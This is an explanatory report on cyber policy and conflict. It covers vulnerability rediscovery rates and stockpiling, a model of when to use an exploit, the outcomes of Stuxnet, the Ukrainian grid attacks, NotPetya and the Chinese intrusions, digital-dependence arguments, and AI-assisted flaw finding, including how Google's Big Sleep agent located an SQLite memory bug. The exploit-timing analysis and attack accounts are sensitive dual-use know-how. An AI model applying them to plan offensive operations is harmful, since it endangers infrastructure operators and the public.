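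The studies also count different events. Ablon and Bogart compare one private collection with public knowledge, so a flaw that a foreign agency had also found and kept secret still counts as undiscovered. The blogger hboeck objects that the data cannot show how many flaws outsiders had found. Ablon and Bogart say they would have preferred to compare the collection with an adversary's. They call public discovery a weak substitute.

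The Harvard study has a different limitation. Its data covers only a short period because people have little reason to report a flaw after the patch is public. Criminals also rarely report what they find. In this data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. This suggests that many people were searching the same code at once, but it is weak evidence about a flaw that has already stayed secret for three years.

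Neither study measures the chance that a hostile party will find a flaw an agency has kept. RAND's rediscovery rate is closer to a minimum for flaws held by an agency, and Herr and colleagues decline to apply their rates to government stocks. Herr told CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate should mean keeping fewer flaws or examining each decision more strictly. Lawfare argues that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose the NSA's flaws.

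### Are flaws sparse or dense?

The rediscovery rate also bears on an older argument about how many flaws software contains. If a program has 1,000 equally findable flaws and a rival finds 50 a year, the rival has a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw in a year. If the program has only 100 flaws, the chance is 50%.

If flaws are dense, an agency takes little risk by keeping one secret, and disclosing it does little for defenders because attackers can find another. The sparser flaws are, the more dangerous it is to keep one secret and the more each repair helps, because it removes a larger share of what attackers could find. According to Ablon and Bogart, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who later co-wrote the Harvard study, thought flaws were plentiful, while Dan Geer thought they were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them.

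A low rediscovery rate does not prove that flaws are plentiful, because they may be few but very hard to find. Some flaws are also much easier to find than others. In the Harvard data, one flaw drew 11 duplicate reports, while most drew none. The same software may therefore have a few obvious flaws that many people find, along with many obscure ones that almost nobody finds. An agency deciding whether to disclose a flaw would need to know which kind it has.

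### What happens to a stock of 100 flaws

If someone else finds a flaw with probability *r* each year, the chance that it is still exclusive after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5.76% a year, the chance after five years is 0.9424^5, or about 0.74, so an agency that starts with 100 exclusive flaws can expect to have about 74 left.

The rate would be much higher if ten parties each had an independent 10% chance of finding a given flaw every year. The chance that at least one of them would find it that year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Many parties running similar AI models might find flaws at a rate like this, but the number is hypothetical.

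| Yearly rate | Exclusive after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half are left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart) | 94 | 84 | 74 | 55 | 11.7 years |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 87 | 67 | 51 | 26 | 5.1 years |
| 65% (hypothetical) | 35 | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 0 | 8 months |

At either study's rate, an agency can plan to use a flaw for years. At 65%, it would lose about two-thirds of its exclusive flaws before the charter's first yearly review. It also would not know which ones, since a rival who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret. Even at 5.76%, the chance that all 100 flaws are still exclusive after a year is about 0.3%.

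A constant rate is a simplification. People tend to find the easy flaws early, so those that remain may stay exclusive for longer than the formula suggests. Parties with similar AI models would also tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make a single average misleading. The formula leaves out theft, which could take the number of exclusive flaws from 94 to zero in a day.

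### China's 48-hour rule

The VEP covers flaws that American agencies find or buy. In July 2021, China issued rules requiring companies that provide software or network hardware there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules took effect that September and apply whether a company finds a flaw itself or hears about it from someone else. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre.

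The rules also forbid researchers to publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless the vendor and the ministry agree. Researchers may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. China presents the rules as a way to get flaws fixed quickly, and they do require vendors to make repairs. But a patch often takes weeks, so officials can learn about a flaw long before users are safe. This early knowledge gives the state something like NOBUS without having to find the flaw first, although the advantage normally ends when users install the patch. The published rules contain no equivalent of the VEP's vote on whether the state may use what it learns.

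In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used logging library. The engineer privately told the American foundation that maintains the library, as coordinated disclosure calls for. Chinese media reported the next month that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry.

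## What cyber operations achieved in sabotage, war and coercion, 2007 to 2022

A government that keeps a software flaw secret usually does so to gather intelligence, but many people expected cyber operations to achieve much more. After attackers overwhelmed Estonian government websites in 2007, officials and commentators increasingly warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and of wars that hackers could win in moments. By 2022 there had been enough sabotage and wartime hacking to check those warnings against results. Skilled people carried out nearly all of these operations without capable AI.

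### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. The worm made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts that harmed them without destroying them, while the operators' control panel showed nothing unusual. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, say it escaped detection for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

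Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) puts the worm's development time at five years, but Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm in June 2010, after it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond Natanz.

Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. Losing a fifth of the centrifuges for two months is equivalent to losing only about 12 days of the plant's full output, so most of the delay would have to come from other effects, such as the time engineers spent looking for the cause. Still, a six-month delay may have been very valuable. Delay mattered much more before Iran could build a weapon than it would have afterwards, and bombing the plant instead could have started a war.

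Iran soon launched cyber attacks of its own. In 2012 one of them spread to 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but its critical systems ran on separate networks, and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev consider the precedent Stuxnet set for industrial sabotage a further drawback for its makers, although it also made American infrastructure operators take the danger seriously. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) describes Stuxnet as less of a break with the past, because spies had used cyber techniques since the 1980s and armed forces since the 1990s.

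*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) uses the case to argue that hacking gives strong states a small extra advantage over weaker ones, contrary to the popular idea that it favours the weak. Lindsay also concluded that working cyber weapons are hard enough to build that defence is more feasible than people thought. He argued that cyber attacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because a state that is afraid of starting a war may turn to sabotage and limit the damage to avoid escalation.

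In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, Kello (2013) rated cyber weapons higher because they let states do more harm to each other without going to war. Lindsay and Kello continued the argument in a published exchange, *A Cyber Disagreement*. Stuxnet partly supports both views. Its makers needed five years, which suggests that such attacks are difficult, but they damaged a guarded nuclear plant without provoking a war.

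The six-month figure may also cover only part of what a wider effort achieved. Morton describes Stuxnet as the centrepiece of a covert American campaign against Iran, code-named Olympic Games. In the Hertie School's summary of a later talk, Lindsay treats it as one part of two decades of campaigns.

### Power cuts and war in Ukraine

Maschmeyer studied five disruptive cyber operations in Russia's conflict with Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews with Ukrainian experts. Investigators link four of the operations to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service.

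Sandworm began preparing the first power cut in May 2014 by emailing staff at energy companies an attachment about Ukraine's railways that contained malware, and a recipient opened it. The group took another five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment, and fourteen more to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 it disconnected about 30 substations, cutting power to 230,000 people. Staff switched to manual control and restored the supply within six hours. The lost electricity was about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption. The attack succeeded partly through luck, since all the companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier and done nothing.

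A year later the group attacked the grid in Kyiv with malware that could, in theory, have caused lasting damage to equipment. The attempt to damage equipment failed because the hackers had entered the wrong network addresses. The attack still cut off enough electricity for perhaps 600,000 households, but the outage began just before midnight, and the grid operator, having learned from the year before, restored power in 75 minutes.

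The table compares four of the Ukrainian operations with Stuxnet.

| Operation | Preparation | Immediate effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | 5 years | About 1,000 centrifuges out of action | About 2 months |
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down just before a presidential vote | 20 hours at most |
| Power cut in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | 6 hours |
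| Power cut in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | 203 megawatts lost overnight | 75 minutes |
| BadRabbit, which encrypted victims' data, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | Short, with no lasting damage |

None of these operations was part of a battle. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared cyber attacks with physical violence in Ukraine and in Syria's civil war to test whether hacking affected the fighting. They found little or no effect. They also found that hackers on both sides in Ukraine struggled even to respond to battlefield events, and that the timing of cyber actions in Syria was unrelated to the fighting. This method could miss slower benefits, such as stolen plans that help an offensive a year later, but it should detect the attacks people had feared most, those that disable an enemy's systems just before an assault.

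On 24 February 2022, as its tanks prepared to invade Ukraine, Russia hacked the satellite system that the American company Viasat ran for Ukraine. Reed (2023) considers this a likely attempt to disrupt Ukrainian communications. The Carnegie Endowment's study of Russian cyber operations in the war calls it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack made communication harder for troops at the front. Radio jamming, by contrast, did give Russia an edge in the battle for Kyiv. Russia also opened the war with a wave of attacks that deleted data, but after the initial invasion its cyber attacks did negligible damage. One likely reason is that Russia chose the date of the invasion and could prepare for it, but could not spend 19 months preparing for each new turn in the fighting.

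### Why cyber threats rarely work

Gartzke (2013), in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, argues that cyber weapons are poorly suited to making an opponent give way by threat alone. A target will give in only if it believes that the attack will follow and that the harm will be unacceptable. Someone who threatens to shut down a power grid therefore has to offer proof, and the most convincing proof is to show how they would get in. The grid's operator can then close that way in, whereas a missile still works after its owner has displayed it.

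Anonymity makes coercion harder. It protects an attacker from retaliation, but a target can't make concessions to someone it can't identify, and the demand might come from an impostor. Even if the target gives in, the attacker can't prove it will still be able to attack next year, so the target has little reason to keep its side of the bargain.

Borghard and Lonergan also discuss how to make a threat credible without revealing how it would be carried out, in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017). *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) adds that a government may not have a suitable cyber attack ready when it wants to retaliate, and that the effects are uncertain even if it does. Borghard and Lonergan think these limits help explain why cyber conflicts have not escalated in the way many people feared.

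Gartzke argues that even when a state attacks without first making a threat, temporary damage changes little unless somebody takes advantage of it, usually with military force. He concludes that cyber attacks will mostly help states that are already strong, since they have the forces to follow up. The Ukrainian cases fit this argument well. The two power cuts changed nothing, and no assault accompanied them. The Viasat attack may have helped the invasion it accompanied.

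Cyber threats and harassment have occasionally won concessions. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviewed how states used cyber operations against their rivals between 2000 and 2014. Disruption and spying produced no visible change in the target's behaviour in the short term. The rare concessions usually followed American operations, often ones that damaged the target's systems. This supports Gartzke's view that strong states benefit most from cyber operations, but it is hard to tell how far the concessions resulted from the hacking and how far from fear of American power in general.

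*On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) examines the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. Sony cancelled the cinema release of a comedy about the North Korean leader, but released the film after all within days. The coercion worked only briefly, and in large part because of a threat of physical violence against cinemas.

Gartzke's argument applies less to a state that knows of many software flaws, because the state could reveal one to prove its skill and keep the rest secret. The target would still have to guess whether the others gave access to anything important. A War on the Rocks article proposes using zero-days to make coercive threats, but acknowledges that most cyber attacks don't rely on them.

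### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer attributes the poor results in Ukraine to how hackers have to work. They must find a flaw in a system somebody else designed, exploit it unnoticed, gain control, and keep it long enough to produce the effect they want. He argues that an attacker can therefore maximise at most two of speed, intensity (how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach) and control. Hurrying leaves less time to study the target, which makes mistakes more likely. Attacking more systems increases the chance that a victim will notice, and avoiding both problems takes time.

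The hackers attacked the election commission quickly because Ukraine had called the vote unexpectedly, and they overlooked the backups the commission used to restore its systems. BadRabbit reused much of the code from NotPetya, an attack a few months earlier that did serious economic damage but spread out of control, even into Russia. The hackers took twice as long over BadRabbit as over NotPetya and kept it under control, but it achieved almost nothing.

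Probably only an operation that succeeded on all three measures would have counted against the theory. Maschmeyer treats early discovery, failure and quick recovery as signs of weak control, so most disappointing operations will appear to confirm the theory. The Kyiv attack had the longest preparation of the five and still failed because of a basic mistake. He attributes this to the attack's greater intensity, but it could just as easily have been carelessness. All five cases also involve the same two countries.

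In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, so hacking becomes less useful as the goal becomes more urgent and important. According to a review in Lawfare, his later book goes further and finds that cyber operations are often less effective than older methods of subversion.

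Much of the preparation time in these cases went into studying unfamiliar systems and writing code for them. A capable AI model could shorten that work and so ease the trade-off. But it wouldn't stop victims from switching to manual control or restoring a backup, which is how Ukraine limited the damage in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

### Many small gains

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think that states gain from hacking through constant small operations whose results accumulate, and that it is a mistake to look for decisive attacks or successful threats instead. As Lonergan (2022) summarises his argument, Fischerkeller holds that rivals in cyberspace are in "constant contact", which makes deterrence unworkable, so a state should operate continuously. Over time, rivals would learn from each other's behaviour what each will tolerate, and settle into an "agreed competition". Harknett and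 Max Smeets have also argued that such campaigns can shift the balance of power without military violence.

Chinese espionage is probably the best example. Axelrod and Iliev describe how the Chinese army spied on American defence and industrial companies for years, even though its victims often caught it. The spying could continue because many companies hadn't installed patches for known flaws, and some took years to notice they had been hacked. Few of these thefts mattered much individually, but by 2013 President Obama's national security adviser was calling cyber security "key to the future" of relations with China.

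The total gain is very hard to measure. Maschmeyer thinks a campaign of this kind would probably need decades to succeed, and by then nobody could separate its effects from those of other events. In the case he studied, Ukraine stayed on its pro-European course despite years of attacks. Constant operations also depend less than sabotage does on exclusive knowledge of zero-days, because an attacker can get in with n-days if many targets are slow to patch.

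### When to use a flaw that may expire

A state that holds a secret flaw has to decide when to use it. Smeets stresses that cyber weapons are temporary, because each works only until the target closes the way in. Using the flaw risks revealing it, but a state that waits could lose it if someone else finds it too. Axelrod and Iliev built a simple model of this choice.

The model depends on three things. The *stakes* are what the attacker would gain by using the exploit now. The attacker knows today's stakes and how often high or low stakes occur, but not when they will occur. *Persistence* (P) is the chance that an unused exploit will still work next year. *Stealth* (S) is the chance that an exploit used now will still work next year. The attacker uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least a threshold, T.

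Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. A discount factor *w* makes next year's gains worth less than this year's. The value V of holding the exploit is then

V = *q*(G + *w*SV) + (1 − *q*)*w*PV.

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the exploit, gains G and may be able to use it again. The second covers years in which the attacker waits. Solving for V gives

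V = *q*G / [1 − *w*P + *qw*(P − S)].

In the main example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. The discount factor is 0.9. Using an exploit halves its chance of surviving the year, so S is half of P. The table gives the value of the exploit under each policy.

| Use it when the stakes are at least | P = 10% | P = 50% | P = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | **3.66** | **4.52** | 5.88 |
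| 2 | 3.52 | **4.52** | 6.32 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 4.29 | **6.52** |
| 4 | 2.68 | 3.77 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 2.93 | 5.64 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.70 | 3.88 |

Suppose the die shows 2. An attacker whose exploit has 90% persistence gains 2 by using it now, plus 2.64 (0.9 × 0.45 × 6.52) for the chance of using it again, for a total of 4.64. Waiting is worth 5.28 (0.9 × 0.9 × 6.52), so the attacker should wait. If persistence is only 10%, using the exploit now is worth about 2.16 and waiting about 0.33, so the attacker should use it immediately, even if the die shows 1.

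Ablon and Bogart's rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year means a persistence of about 94%, and under the same formula the attacker should still wait for stakes of 3 or more. At the previous section's hypothetical rate of 65%, persistence falls to 35% and the attacker should use the exploit at any stakes. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that only about 3% to 5% of flaws in two browsers were independently rediscovered over three years, so an exploit for one of those flaws would have had a persistence close to 100%. They predicted that more searching would lower persistence and lead attackers to use exploits sooner.

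Rare but very high stakes make patience more valuable. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker whose exploit has 90% persistence should wait for a stake of 16 or 32. If the exploit has 10% persistence, the attacker should still use it immediately.

High stealth has the opposite effect, because an attacker who can probably use an exploit again loses little by using it now. Axelrod and Iliev say Stuxnet's makers had to act early because it relied on four zero-days and so had low persistence. This may overstate the pressure to act early. If each flaw had an independent 5.76% chance of becoming public in a year, there would be about a 79% chance that all four stayed secret for that year. Stuxnet was also built to avoid detection, and at 80% persistence the model's best threshold for using an exploit falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 10% to 70%. Good stealth and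 high stakes could therefore explain the early use even if persistence was not low.

The model has only one attacker, who need not consider how a rival will respond. Axelrod and Iliev leave a two-sided version to later work. They warn that defenders can learn little from a quiet period about how exposed they are, because an attacker with long-lasting exploits may be saving them for a crisis. If flaws start to expire quickly, the model predicts more attacks in ordinary times, over smaller stakes.

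## Digital dependence as a limit on cyber power

A real government has to consider how its target will respond, unlike the lone attacker in Axelrod and Iliev's model. A country that runs its banks, hospitals and armed forces on networks has more to lose from an exchange of cyber attacks than one that doesn't, so it may be reluctant to attack even if it has the best hackers.

When American officials were deciding how to answer Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, some of President Obama's advisers thought the United States would lose more than Russia in an all-out cyber war, according to accounts excerpted in Schneier on Security's *An Example of Deterrence in Cyberspace*. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, feared that Russia might shut down the electrical grid. Healey complains in *Not The Cyber Deterrence the United States Wants* that people usually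 assume the United States will be the one deterring others. The officials also thought that hacking Russia in secret would undermine their demand that Russia stop doing the same, so it is hard to say how much the fear of retaliation restrained them.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that the technology that makes an army powerful also gives its enemies something to attack. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), she gives the example of an old Soviet anti-aircraft missile. A digital upgrade raises its advertised chance of destroying a target from 50% to between 72% and 99%, and reduces the training its operators need. But an enemy can attack the upgraded radar's software and the network it connects to. Operators who have only used the digital display may also be unable to recognise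 false data and override it.

The argument goes from the single weapon to the whole armed forces in five steps:

1. Armed forces adopt digital systems because they fight better with them.
2. They stop maintaining the older methods, which are slow and expensive to keep up. A "digitally-enabled" force can still fight without its networks, but a "digitally-dependent" one cannot.
3. The networks become a target whose loss would weaken many weapons at once.
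4. A weaker enemy that expects to lose an ordinary war has good reason to attack those networks first.
5. The stronger state knows this, so it has a reason to strike even earlier and destroy whatever the enemy would use against its networks.

The last two steps make this a paradox, because the stronger side may feel pressure to start a war it would probably win anyway. Schneider compares digital networks to the internal combustion engine, which made armed forces more powerful but also dependent on oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor partly because an American oil embargo threatened to immobilise its navy.

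The fifth step is the least convincing for purely cyber threats. A first strike can destroy missiles aimed at satellites, but it can't reliably remove hackers who are already inside a network. The argument also assumes that attack is easier than defence in cyberspace. Schneider called this the consensus in 2016, but other scholars have since questioned it.

Schneider recommends keeping manual backups and training people to fight without networks, even though this makes the force less effective day to day. American nuclear command still used floppy disks in 2016. Government auditors wanted them replaced, but Schneider pointed out that the disks' age made the system harder to hack.

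A network's shape matters as well as its age. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that a network with a few large hubs is fast and easy to control, but an attacker can disable most of it by hitting one hub. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them survives such attacks but costs more or works more slowly. She expects hubs to tempt an enemy into a deliberate first strike. Where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, she expects a higher risk of escalation by mistake, because an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. These hypotheses are drawn from network theory, and there is no set of real nuclear crises to test them on.

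### What war-game players did

War games give some evidence of how people behave when they know their networks are exposed. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, the American side launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had done damage. Players were more willing to put systems on nuclear alert than to hack the enemy.

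Players also never retaliated for a cyber attack, even though the organisers told them who was responsible. American vulnerability could explain why players were slow to start hacking, but it doesn't easily explain why they ignored attacks on themselves. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider says she suspects the cause is emotional, because people first have to work out whether a failure was an accident or an attack, and by then the urge to hit back has weakened.

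Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested the effect of vulnerability more directly, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. The organisers randomly assigned each team to be told one of four things: that it had an exploit that could stop the neighbour launching nuclear weapons, that the neighbour had such an exploit against it, that both were true, or that neither was. The table shows what the teams chose in the more intense of two scenarios, in which the neighbour had invaded.

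| What the team had | Teams | Cyber attack on the enemy's nuclear command | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | Just over 30%, for these two groups together | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | As above | 0% |

Vulnerable teams still used the exploit. Some said they used it because they felt exposed, which fits the paradox's logic of striking first. But vulnerability did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons. Many players in the vulnerability-only group said it made them more cautious, because they doubted their own weapons would work. Teams with an exploit took the greatest risks, and many combined it with plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces by other means. The 30% in the table are teams that had no exploit but wrote one into their plans anyway.

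The nuclear figures come from only eight or nine teams, and no opponent responded to their moves. The exploit was also far more powerful than anything likely to exist. Still, the game gives little evidence that dependence reliably restrains a state with a good cyber weapon. Some vulnerable teams also increased the danger by letting junior commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons if the network failed.

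Other studies question how far such findings apply to real crises. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* challenges the assumption that leaders can use reversible cyber attacks to calm a crisis. In *Playing the Future*, Curry finds that major cyber operations tend to come at the start of a conflict and focus on infrastructure, which is closer to what the paradox predicts.

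### NotPetya: damage far from the target

On 27 June 2017, Sandworm used an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, to distribute the destructive malware NotPetya. It spread inside company networks through the EternalBlue exploit and stolen passwords, and scrambled data while posing as ransomware. It reached other countries through the networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

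The attack showed how much a global company could depend on one small supplier in one country. Microsoft had released a patch for the EternalBlue flaw 105 days earlier, but the malware could still use a stolen password to infect a patched computer. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

The choice of a Ukrainian tax program strongly suggests that Ukraine was the target. We can only infer whether the hackers wanted the damage abroad, expected it or didn't care. Russian companies were among the victims, so Russia's own dependence on networks evidently did not prevent the attack.

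### Volt Typhoon: access without an attack

Microsoft and several governments disclosed in May 2023 that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure, including organisations in Guam, where the United States has important military bases. In February 2024, American agencies confirmed intrusions in communications, energy, transport and water. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. It mostly used the administrators' own tools, which made it hard to notice. It also hid its traffic by sending it through hundreds of small-office routers, most of them so old that their makers no longer issued patches.

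The agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They reasoned that many of the victims had little worth spying on and that the intruders were trying to reach industrial equipment. The inference is plausible, but the group has not shut anything down. China publicly denies involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials made indirect remarks that the Americans present understood as linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

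Kane, Webber and colleagues, in *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, describe a hypothetical enemy that could use such access to attack American infrastructure, aiming to limit the government's choices, delay troop movements and cause hardship for civilians. Kallberg (2019), in *After a cyberattack, the waiting is the hardest part*, doubts that attacks on infrastructure generally give an enemy the benefit it wants. Even so, the possibility of such an attack could make an American president hesitate without China having to make an explicit threat, which it might struggle to make credible.

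An attacker might also do a lot of harm without provoking a war. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* describes a 2017 game in which about 125 participants faced 33 attacks on American infrastructure. They found no level of economic loss that they would treat as armed conflict, but they considered any attack that killed someone a national security incident. The attacks on electricity, transport and wastewater were the worst because failures there spread to other sectors.

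### Salt Typhoon: spying through the telephone network

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into telecoms companies in intrusions that became public in autumn 2024. By the end of that year, the White House had counted nine American telecoms companies among the victims. The hackers reportedly obtained the call records of more than a million people and listened to some calls by people in politics. They also reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and been active in 80 countries.

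The purpose of these intrusions is clearer than Volt Typhoon's, because call records and wiretap systems are obvious targets for spies. Control of a telecoms company's routers might also let hackers disrupt its service, but there is no public evidence that Salt Typhoon planned to. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and its allies said they had seen the hackers use only publicly known flaws, including one from 2018. Using an AI model to find new zero-days would not have fixed these flaws, because the companies needed to install patches that already existed.

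### Why infrastructure patches slowly

A country with the best AI model could reduce the danger of its digital dependence by finding the flaws in its own systems first, but only if the owners install the repairs. Verizon reports a median of 43 days for repairs, but some industrial equipment takes longer because it may run for decades and stop for maintenance once a year. A hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and the manufacturer may have to approve any change. Some manufacturers have stopped supporting their equipment or gone out of business.

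Caution about updates is also reasonable. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines.

In the earlier head-start example, defenders closed 75% of the flaws they found in 200 days. If triage and patch-writing still took 25 days, but each machine accepted patches only at a yearly shutdown, with these dates spread evenly through the year, the average machine would have only about 21% of the flaws closed by day 200. More than half of the machines would have none closed, because their shutdown would come either before the first patch or after the attackers had caught up.

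The government often can't order repairs or make them itself. At a U.S. Naval War College game, Mark Montgomery, then director of a congressional commission on cyber strategy, pointed out that private companies own and run much of the infrastructure that matters to national security. Control Global's *The gap between war games and reality* warns that the government may have too few specialists in industrial control systems to help every utility in a widespread attack.

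An AI lead could therefore increase a state's power to attack faster than it reduces the state's own exposure. That would bring the state closer to the position Schneider describes, very capable but also seriously vulnerable. AI may still help with the slow steps, for example by writing patches for abandoned software or finding connections that a power station doesn't need. Disconnecting an old machine from the internet can protect it even when nobody can patch it.

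### AI systems as a new dependence

The armed forces are adding AI to the networks that worry Schneider. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), she explains that American intelligence now comes from many sensors, so losing a few sensors matters less than it used to. AI can also help analysts fill the gaps when sensors fail. But the data goes to a few large processing centres, which creates new hubs to attack. She considers attacks that corrupt trusted data the most dangerous for escalation, and she warns that more AI in intelligence networks increases the risk of such manipulation.

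Civilian AI creates its own hubs. If many hospitals, banks and security teams rely on a few models, an attack on one developer or its data centres could interrupt all of them, including the teams trying to repair the damage. The data centres also depend on the power grid, and problems in either can spread to the other. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia, which involved no hackers, caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at once. This suddenly removed some 1,500 megawatts of demand, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage under control.

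### What dependence gives in return

Digital economies are also rich, so they can pay for skilled defenders, spare equipment and quick recovery. Maersk rebuilt most of its network in about ten days. Countries that are home to the main software and cloud companies can also get flaws fixed at the source, and those companies see attacks on customers worldwide. A simple count of what each side could lose leaves out these benefits, which weigh against Lawfare's argument that digital networks give America's adversaries an asymmetric advantage.

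More dependence can even make a country safer. Shortly before and after Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine moved important government data to cloud servers abroad. A Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war, but the state kept working. Ukraine had come to rely more on foreign technology companies, yet its data was no longer stored in a few buildings that Russia could reach.

Staying less connected is not a reliable defence either. Schneider's own classification includes states that are highly vulnerable but get little military benefit from their technology. Iran kept the control systems at Natanz off the internet, and Stuxnet still reached them. In 2022 a criminal ransomware attack led Costa Rica, a country with no army and few cyber defenders, to declare a national emergency. North Korea has very few connections to the internet, so hackers have few ways in, but the whole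 network is easy to knock out. In early 2022 one American knocked it out repeatedly from his home, in revenge for a North Korean attempt to hack him.

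## AI systems begin to find real flaws, 2016 to March 2026

Skilled people did most of the searching for the flaws used in the attacks described so far. Software helped them, but until about 2024 it worked mainly by trial and error.

### Fuzzing and the 2016 contest

The main automatic method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk input until it crashes. In the file-server example, a fuzzer would eventually send an overlong file name, and the crash would lead a programmer to the missing check. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep and alter any input that reaches new code, so the search gradually moves deeper into the program.

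Fuzzing works less well when a program has strict input requirements. If the server rejects any file that doesn't begin with one particular four-byte value, random guessing would need about 4.3 billion tries on average, or 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. Fuzzers have techniques for simple cases like this one, but they still work poorly on compressed data, unusual encodings and complicated file formats.

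DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested full automation in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in August 2016. Seven systems attacked one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of DARPA's next contest, notes that the 2016 systems had no language models and worked on programs customised for a special operating system. The results suggested that machines could find and fix flaws in small programs, but that people were still needed to do this in real software.

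### How Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite

Google began using language models to improve fuzzing in August 2023. The models wrote the small test programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it is testing, so fuzzers could reach code for which nobody had written such programs. Google (2024) reported that this method had found a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that had contained Heartbleed.

The fuzzer still did the searching in that project. Big Sleep, built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, is an AI agent, a model that can use tools and choose its next step based on the results. In early October 2024 it found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory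 flaw in widely used software.

The team gave the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes. This is easier than searching a whole program from nothing, because one mistake often has others like it nearby. The agent then worked roughly as follows:

1. It read the change and the code around it.
2. It formed a hypothesis, at first a vague one, that SQLite might handle certain search conditions wrongly.
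3. It wrote a test and ran SQLite on it in a debugger. The first attempt failed because the test needed a component missing from that copy of SQLite, so the agent looked for a built-in feature it could use instead.
4. A later test made SQLite crash. The debugger recorded where, and the agent used that record to work out the cause.

SQLite identifies columns by number and uses −1 as a special value for a row's own identifier. One function treated −1 as an ordinary column number and so wrote outside the memory reserved for it. The agent found this mistake while looking for a slightly different one, which is also common when people do this work.

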